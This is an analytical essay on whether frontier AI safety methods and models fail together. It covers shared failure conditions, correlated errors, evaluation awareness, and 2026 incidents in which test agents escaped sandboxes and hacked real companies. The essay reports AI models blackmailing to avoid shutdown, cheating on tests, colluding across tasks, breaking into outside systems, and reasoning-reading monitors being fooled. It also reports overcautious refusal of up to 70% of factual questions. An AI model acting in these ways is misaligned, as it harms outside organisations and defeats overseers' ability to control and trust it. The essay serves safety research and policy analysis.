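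They also cite an experiment in which standard methods failed together. Researchers deliberately gave a model a "backdoor", so that it misbehaved whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Training on human feedback, on good answers or against attacks could leave the backdoor in place, even when the methods were combined.

Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair, because the only failure condition they share is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai want developers to study how to combine them. The obstacle is that nobody had shown debate to work in a leading general-purpose model when they wrote. Debate also assumes that a model learns its abilities and good behaviour in one process, but developers now add most of the good behaviour after pretraining.

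Developers could get much of the same benefit sooner by combining human feedback with representation engineering. By Dung and Mai's assessment, these methods share only two failure conditions, early deception and dangerous generalisation. Both also fit into the current training sequence.

Scientist AI is the only method that avoids dangerous generalisation, because it doesn't depend on teaching a model good aims. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that fears falling behind has little reason to build it.

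### How reliable are the marks?

The marks are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A method counts as at risk if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under a given condition, so a 5% chance and a 95% chance get the same mark. Two methods at risk under the same condition may still fail at different times. The marks also don't show how likely each condition is, though a likely condition matters far more than an unlikely one.

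Some marks in Dung and Mai's table contradict their explanations. They mark iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They mark the effect of capability gains on Scientist AI as unclear, but conclude that these gains are a failure condition, because goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system and a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people even without goals. Their closing discussion omits dangerous generalisation from representation engineering's weaknesses and gives the method a "moderate" safety tax, though the table treats the tax as no problem. These inconsistencies appear in both the October 2025 preprint and the version published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference.

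The explanation is probably right about iterated amplification and deception, because the later discussion lists only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to that risk. If the marks matched the explanations, iterated amplification would have four failure conditions instead of two, only one fewer than human feedback. Dung and Mai count it among the methods with the fewest weaknesses, but it would no longer belong there. Capability gains and early deception would each threaten five methods. The result for the three common methods would not change.

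The result for debate and representation engineering is less certain. Dung and Mai treat debate as safe from early deception because a successful debate would expose a deceptive model. But they mark weak-to-strong training as at risk, even though they say good enough feedback might prevent deception there too. By the same standard, debate would also be at risk, and debate and representation engineering would share two failure conditions instead of one. Dung and Mai are also generous to representation engineering. They expect it to work at any level of capability, but they warn in their introduction that it might fail if important behaviour has no stable pattern inside the model.

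They left out evaluations and monitoring to keep the analysis manageable, but they regard both as promising additions because these work so differently from the methods in the table. All three companies rely heavily on monitoring and restricted access, so the table can't show that a company's whole plan would fail. An AI monitor would probably be at risk from collusion, early deception and large capability gains, so it would fill fewer of the gaps than its absence from the table suggests. Restricting a model's access would fill more of them because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

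### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Dangerous generalisation threatens more of the methods than any other condition. If it occurred, the companies would also be wrong in their shared premise that good behaviour learned in training will carry over to new situations.

So far, alignment training has mostly generalized to new situations. Billions of ordinary conversations go well although nobody trained a model on those exact conversations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

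Anthropic found a serious exception in 2025, when it put models from many developers into fictional ethical dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame the blackmail mainly on a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of chats, but in the test the model used tools and acted on its own. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in science fiction do. In a variant of one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

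They then compared ways of closing the gap in Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
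| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data was the least similar to the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Training on it matched the best test result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios similar to the tests improved the test scores but not the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the developer loses a warning sign and may leave the underlying problem in place.

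The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, and when the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training.

In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, though the researchers used only training environments that targeted harmlessness.

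Other work also supports the premise. Chen and colleagues found that their automated researchers' best fixes still worked in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on the documents. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means they can't tell what a set of good examples will teach without knowing what the model learned before.

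Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how tests could mislead a developer. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its measured misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because it was better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being in a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This form of representation engineering revealed a problem that ordinary tests had missed, which supports Dung and Mai's view that the method has different weaknesses from other alignment methods.

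The perfect scores of later Claude models should also be treated with some caution. Anthropic had published the blackmail scenario by the time it trained most of them, so their training data may have included descriptions of it. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence because it finished pretraining before the scenario was published. In a later study of other simulated workplaces, Anthropic found new problems, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

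*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a gloomier view from inside Anthropic. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team is shifting towards work that could help soon, such as predicting how training will affect a model's alignment and looking inside models for misbehaviour that their written reasoning doesn't reveal.

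Lindsey's view and the findings of Kutasov and colleagues are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data, and the behaviour learned from the most obvious one carried over poorly. Their work shows that developers can make good behaviour carry over further, but not that they can predict when it will. Developers still have to test for this, and evaluation awareness makes the tests less reliable.

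The hardest case is when a model could actually escape human control. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these situations "dangerous inputs" and wants models whose motives would keep them from going rogue even then. Developers can't safely test this by giving a model a real chance to escape, so the evidence has to come from safer situations, and a capable model may be able to tell that these don't offer such a chance.

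### What if an adversary looks for the gaps?

Dung and Mai borrow their approach from fields such as nuclear safety, where most failures are accidents. Unrelated failures rarely coincide by chance, but an adversary can make them coincide. A burglar, for example, can learn the alarm code, bring meat for the guard dog and wait until the neighbours are on holiday. A hostile user or a misaligned model might likewise make an AI company's safeguards fail together, even if their failures were unrelated in ordinary use.

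If three safeguards each fail in 1% of situations for unrelated reasons, all three fail together in one situation in a million. That is reassuring if situations arise at random. But an adversary needs to find only one such situation, and a billion possible situations would include about a thousand of them.

This objection is strongest once a model already has bad aims. Most of the seven methods are meant to stop such aims from developing, and at that stage there may be no adversary. If human and AI judges both reward flattery because it sounds helpful, the model will learn to flatter without anyone planning it. Analyzing shared causes works well for that kind of failure.

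It suits early deception less well, because a deceptive model could work against the rest of its own training. Dung and Mai include deception and collusion among their conditions but assess them separately. A deceptive model would have a reason to collude, so the two are more likely to occur together than separate assessments suggest.

An adversary also has to find the gap without getting caught. Computer security teams use several layers of defence even against intelligent attackers, partly because an attacker may set off an alarm while trying to get through one. If an attacker needs 100 attempts and each has a 5% chance of exposing him, he will complete them all unnoticed only about 0.6% of the time. That protection depends on somebody noticing the attempts and responding. It would be much weaker against a model that could find the gap by reasoning, perhaps with help from published papers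 about the safeguards, and succeed at the first attempt.

Shared weaknesses raise the risk of joint failure even more under deliberate attack than by accident, because one trick may defeat several methods. Dung and Mai's warning about human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training therefore holds despite the objection. The objection is a stronger challenge to their hopes for debate and representation engineering, because two methods with different weaknesses may rarely fail together by accident but still do so under attack. Before relying on this pair, a developer would need to have skilled attackers try to defeat both at once.

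## Do different companies' models fail in the same ways in practice?

Two alignment methods can share a weakness in theory without the resulting models failing together. To test whether the models do fail together, researchers have to give models from different companies the same tasks and check whether they fail on the same ones more often than would happen by chance, given each model's failure rate.

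Average failure rates don't show whether models fail in the same scenarios. If two models each cheat in 10 of 100 test scenarios, they could cheat in the same ten or have none in common. If their failures are unrelated, both will cheat in about one scenario. Models with different averages can also fail together. If one model cheats in two scenarios and another in fifty, the first model's two may be among the second's fifty.

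### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had picked the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
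| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than random choice would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because people who write exams try to make some wrong answers tempting, and two students who had never met would often choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models appear to be wrong together.

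Two models agreed more if they came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were about the same size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy added 5 points and sharing a developer added 7. Frontier developers all build highly accurate models, so their models may share more mistakes than the average pair does. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

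In one especially close pair on Helm, a model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought both for a second opinion would have gained very little.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models go wrong on the same question. A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to measuring that. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 jobs, and each simulated employer picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 employers, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' decisions had been unrelated. Some of those applicants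 were no doubt poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, and some employers must have drawn the same model, but applying to 20 employers still gave people far fewer than 20 separate chances.

### Blackmail and cheating

The causes of misbehavior could be quite different from the causes of wrong answers to chemistry questions. Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called *agentic misalignment*, which recorded Claude Opus 4's high rate of blackmail, gives more direct evidence of how models misbehave. It put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in the same simulated workplaces. Each model had a goal and faced an obstacle that only a harmful act would remove.

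Models from every major developer showed at least some harmful behaviour, such as blackmail or leaking company secrets. Anthropic concludes, in a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that the behaviour is "not a quirk of any particular company's approach".

That conclusion is reasonable, because a mistake by one company's trainers couldn't explain bad behaviour in every company's models. But it is weaker than a finding that the models fail together. Every developer's models would show "some" harmful behaviour even if one model only blackmailed people and another only leaked documents. The scenarios also made harm the way to reach the goal, so they don't measure how often models would cause harm in ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. The shared weakness may not have lasted, since later Claude models passed the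 blackmail test.

More recent tests found large differences. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

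The cheating rates of Google's two models differ by almost 55 points, while those of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic differ by about three. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to how often it cheats. The rates also depend on what testers count as cheating. AISI counts any step outside a task's permitted scope, as well as anything the rules explicitly forbid. A different definition would change the numbers, but it probably wouldn't remove a gap of nearly eighty to one.

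The differences are good evidence against the idea that all frontier models have the same tendency to cheat, but much weaker evidence that the careful models fail independently. If Astra's and Fable 5.2's failures were unrelated, both would cheat on the same task about once in 3,000 attempts. If Fable 5.2 cheated every time Astra did, both would cheat once in 125 attempts, or 24 times as often. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats most of the time, so if it cheated every time Astra did, the rate at which both cheat would rise only from 0.5% to 0.8%.

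Correlation matters most between well-behaved models, but it is also hardest to measure there because they fail so rarely. In a thousand paired runs, Astra would fail only about eight times, which leaves testers little to compare with Fable 5.2's failures. Both models' failure rates may also be low partly because they recognise tests, which would be a shared weakness that makes both look better than they are.

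### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from several developers reached the internet while taking hacking tests and attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

OpenAI's models went furthest. From 9 July, agents that were stuck on a very hard test looked elsewhere for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, and took a limited amount of private data and the credentials for its messaging platform. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided the work. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

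Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it was different from anything it had handled before, according to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). OpenAI noticed its agents' activity three days later and disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it didn't affect OpenAI's customer data. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

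The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In the most damaging, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

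All four incidents at Anthropic happened in tests built by one outside company, Irregular, which evaluates models' hacking ability for several developers. Other developers had incidents in Irregular's tests too:

| Developer | Known incidents in Irregular's tests | When the developer disclosed them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four | Three on 30 July, one on 9 September |
| OpenAI | One, an attack on a real website | Early August |
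| Meta | One, a break-in at an unnamed organisation | 5 August |
| Google | Three break-ins at companies, all in May | 18 September |

The companies have described these incidents differently. OpenAI attributes its case to a misconfigured test environment. Google says it contacted the affected organisations and worked with its testing partner on changes. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had known about the break-ins since the end of July but felt they didn't require public disclosure.

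In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence to suit what they were already doing, and they were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

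### How governments responded

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

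The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. However, the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the law covers incidents that happened during tests.

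In the United States, senators have mostly asked questions. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that the company's incident raised "fundamental questions" about its safeguards. In *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, midian182 reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and gave its chief executive until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately. On 30 September METR's president gave the Senate written testimony that covered patterns across the industry as well as OpenAI's case.

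### One tester's mistake

Irregular is the clearest common cause. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular confirmed the Gemini break-ins involved the same security problems as incidents with other companies' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had at least one incident in which a fictional target shared its name with a real one, perhaps because the companies had used the same exercise. The nine incidents are therefore closer to one failure than to nine as evidence about how well developers contain their models.

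Irregular shares the blame with the developers. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and nothing else stopped the models when that layer failed.

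The same explanation doesn't work for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was running that test itself. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, but the OpenAI case to an agent that got out on its own. An open internet connection also doesn't explain why a model would attack what it found there. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

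### Did similar training cause the attacks?

The companies all use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating if the task has a flaw. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that training had then reinforced it. Its models also rarely gave up. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks, 22% of the test's 898, that none of them had solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

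In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude started looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching the exercise's intended target. The two companies' incidents were similar in that both had given models a goal that was very hard or impossible to achieve honestly, and the models looked for another way to achieve it.

Anthropic also tested the effect of bad training directly by training a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

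This is good evidence that flawed training can produce such behaviour, and it makes the training explanation plausible for OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the behaviour hadn't become more common during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's agents also cooperated across separate tests, while each of Claude's attacks involved one copy working alone. The two companies' models may have had different faults that led to similar news stories.

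Models from the same company can also differ greatly in how often they misbehave. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Other companies' models behaved similarly in AISI's simulations of its own incident, which is the best evidence so far that the problem isn't specific to Claude.

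Anthropic's incidents also provide a real case of safeguards failing together. Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the attacks. New monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

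### Chance, and the effect of looking

The incidents in Irregular's tests had the same cause, so coincidence isn't a serious explanation for them. It more plausibly explains why Irregular's mistake and OpenAI's break-in came to light in the same summer. But the companies were also running similar hacking tests thousands of times, with some safeguards off, on models that had recently become good at hacking, so two accidents in one year aren't very surprising.

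The incidents with known dates happened between January and July, but the public heard about all the incidents between July and September. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for incidents. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified the relevant developers later that month. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the attacks. Without the Hugging Face incident, some of the others might still be unknown.

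Disclosure can explain when people learned of the failures but not why they happened. It also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as its four, but a company that had searched less might report fewer incidents without being any safer.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A list of incidents can't show whether failures are correlated, because it leaves out the occasions when models behaved well.

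### What would settle it?

The most useful missing number is how many runs had open internet access without leading to an attack. A model that attacked in nearly every run with open access would have a serious problem, whereas one attack in ten thousand of those runs would be a rare accident. Irregular and the four developers could calculate each model's attack rate from their records.

Researchers could then recreate the incidents, run every developer's models through all of them, and record the result for each scenario. If the models failed in the same scenarios more often than their individual failure rates would predict, they would share a weakness, regardless of who ran the original test. If models attacked only in Irregular's exercises, the design of those exercises would be the more likely cause.

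Other developers could test the training explanation by running Anthropic's experiment in reverse, removing the environments that reward cheating and checking whether the attacks stop. To allow for the effect of disclosure, all the developers would have to search the same months in the same way and count incidents by the date they happened.

METR wants independent investigators to have this kind of access, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. So far its access has been narrower. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of July, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, according to the copy of their report posted by beSpacific (2026). METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from before and after the incidents, as well as confidential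 conversations with staff. But investigators would need to run both companies' models in the same tests to learn whether they share a fault.

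## What would make the safeguards more independent?

Safety plans that share a premise are less likely to fail together if some of them include a safeguard that works even when the premise is false. Researchers, companies and governments are trying several ways to add such a safeguard. Each approach still depends on some of the shared premises, and most cost more than a company with close competitors wants to pay.

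### Plans with more than one route to success

Google DeepMind's technical plan works only if at least eight conditions are all true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the plan has a 43% chance of working. Research that raised one of those chances to 99% would raise the plan's chance to only 47%. Adding a second plan that was equally likely to work but depended on different conditions would raise the chance that at least one plan works to 68%.

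*Breadth-first* plans could make the safeguards more independent. A depth-first planner works out a single route in increasing detail, while a breadth-first planner asks what would still work if the first condition were false, then what would work if the next one were false too. The earliest alternatives matter most because they cover the most likely failures. Google DeepMind's plan already has some breadth, since it includes monitoring and restricting a model in case training fails to make it trustworthy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is broader, though it plans for governments. It describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, from light regulation to a global halt, and considers what would have to go right in each.

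Staff who work on a second route to safety aren't available to improve the first. Extra routes also help little if they all rely on tests and monitoring to detect danger.

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposed a broader way to deal with misalignment, which he compares to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The company would train a model in the usual way, then audit it with about half a dozen largely independent methods, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If any audit found a warning sign, staff would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Monitoring after release would give them more chances to catch a problem. Bowman doesn't think any one method is reliable enough, but he expects that no model at roughly the level of a human expert could evade them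 all.

This makes a company much less dependent on the training premise, because it doesn't have to produce a well-behaved model at the first attempt. But it has to recognise when an attempt has failed, so it depends even more on detection, which Bowman names as his key hypothesis. It also needs time to repeat the process and managers who will throw away expensive work.

Some of the obstacles he expected a hidden saboteur to face have shrunk since he wrote. The saboteur would have to tell real opportunities from tests, and recent models more often suspect that they are being tested. It would also have to plan without writing down much of its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra can now solve quite long mathematics problems that way. It would still have to hide its intentions from researchers who examine its internal activity.

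Retraining until a model passes the same audits also raises the risk of ending up with a misaligned one. Suppose 30% of training attempts produce a well-behaved model, 60% produce a misaligned model that the audits catch, and 10% produce one that they miss. A company that keeps trying until a model passes will end up with a misaligned one 25% of the time. Finding and removing the cause after each failure should improve those odds, which is one reason Bowman wants staff to do it before they retrain. He thinks excellent versions of all the methods might hold up over thousands of repetitions, but that with only two or three methods, a handful of repetitions could be enough to let a dangerous model through.

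Bowman also wants researchers to attack the whole set at once by building a misaligned model designed to survive every audit. Anthropic has since found that its audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model trained to conceal its sabotage would be a harder test, and closer to the danger that worries him.

Careful assessment is slow even with existing methods. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on a 60-page report about Claude Opus 4, which used information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe. A company releasing models at OpenAI's recent pace would have launched two more major models before finishing such a report.

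### A different way of building AI

Better audits still examine models that companies build in the usual way. Scientist AI would replace part of that process. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a system without goals of its own that could help human scientists or act as a guardrail on companies' AI agents. In Dung and Mai's table, it is the only method that avoids dangerous generalisation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, later founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

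A much more detailed design followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It has three main parts:

- Labelled data. When somebody writes that X is true, the system's data record only that the person wrote it. The plain statement "X is true" is for measurements, proofs and hypotheses. The system therefore learns to explain what people say, including their threats and lies, instead of imitating them.
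- Training without consequences. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after it gives an answer can count for or against it in training. It has no reason to learn to manipulate people.
- A guardrail. Before another program acts on an answer, the system estimates the harm this could do, and the guardrail withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a thousand.

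Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because nothing in training rewards those errors. These arguments are plausible, but the result is only as reliable as these two estimates, and LawZero has not yet tested its assumptions experimentally. Bengio and colleagues also specify what data labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

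If the argument is right, a developer wouldn't need to instil good values and hope they carried over to new situations, or to catch a model that was hiding bad ones. The developer would still need the system's understanding of facts to carry over, and enough data for the system to recognise a hazard. The argument doesn't cover an honest predictor's mistakes, people who misuse it, or agents that developers build on top of it. As a guardrail, the system would probably share fewer blind spots with Claude or Gemini than a copy of either model would. It might still share some, since it would also learn about the world largely from human writing.

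LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of predictions, but the big companies increasingly sell agents that carry out long tasks, and a company that switched entirely to the less capable Scientist AI could lose its customers. It would give up much less by using Scientist AI as a guardrail, because it could keep its own model. The only drawbacks would be the extra computing power needed and the legitimate actions that the guardrail blocked.

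The project's money and equipment have come mostly from outside the leading developers. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker Nvidia, and in September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. That should pay for serious experiments, but it won't remove companies' incentive to keep building agents.

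### Testers with different tools and incentives

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results. The two companies' models had some opposite faults and some in common. In one test of factual accuracy, Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic also found that every model except OpenAI's o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

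A rival's tests are useful partly because they are unfamiliar to the developer. A developer that has spent months improving its model's score on its own tests may have raised the score without fixing the underlying fault. A rival also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, though it may soften its criticism if its own models will be tested next. Publishing the results makes the plans depend less on managers heeding a private warning. The exercise still relied on tests to detect danger, and neither company would normally give a competitor the access to a model's internals that might reveal what the tests had missed.

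Adding more testers helps much less if they all use the same test. Suppose 20% of dangerous models recognise a certain test and always pass it, and the test misses 12.5% of the rest by chance. One auditor who uses this test will miss 30% of dangerous models. Extra auditors who use it can catch some of the models missed by chance, but they will still miss the 20% that recognise the test.

| Auditors | Dangerous models that all of them miss |
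|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Three with the same test | 20.2% |
| Ten with the same test | 20.0% |
| Two, one of whom uses a different method that misses 40% for unrelated reasons | 12% |

Adding the different method once helps more than repeating the test nine times, even though the method is worse than the test. A government or company that can afford only one more auditor should therefore care more about whether the auditor uses a different method than about how often the auditor is right.

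Auditors also need to gather their own evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR. A reviewer who starts from a company's report can find faulty reasoning in it more easily than evidence the company never collected. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, have a better chance of finding that evidence. Anthropic has begun working with some, and its chief executive wants a law requiring every frontier developer to accept them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

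Other company leaders support outside testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed a bill in Congress to require embedded evaluators, and that Elon Musk wanted the American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. Outside testing would weaken secrecy and let more people leak or steal something. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find. Without that duty, the plans would still depend on managers choosing to act.

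### Delays and halts

A company can also give its existing safeguards more time. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough.

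Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

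The purpose of the delay was to have 100 extra people work on safety for six weeks, and the estimate doesn't measure what they can achieve. If they close a serious gap in security, the delay will be worthwhile even if dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. But they will mostly improve safeguards Anthropic already has, so the delay reduces the company's dependence on slow progress but not on its other premises.

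Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated how long such waits would postpone superintelligence, and Lifland did the same for two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
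|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later for a 60-day wait |

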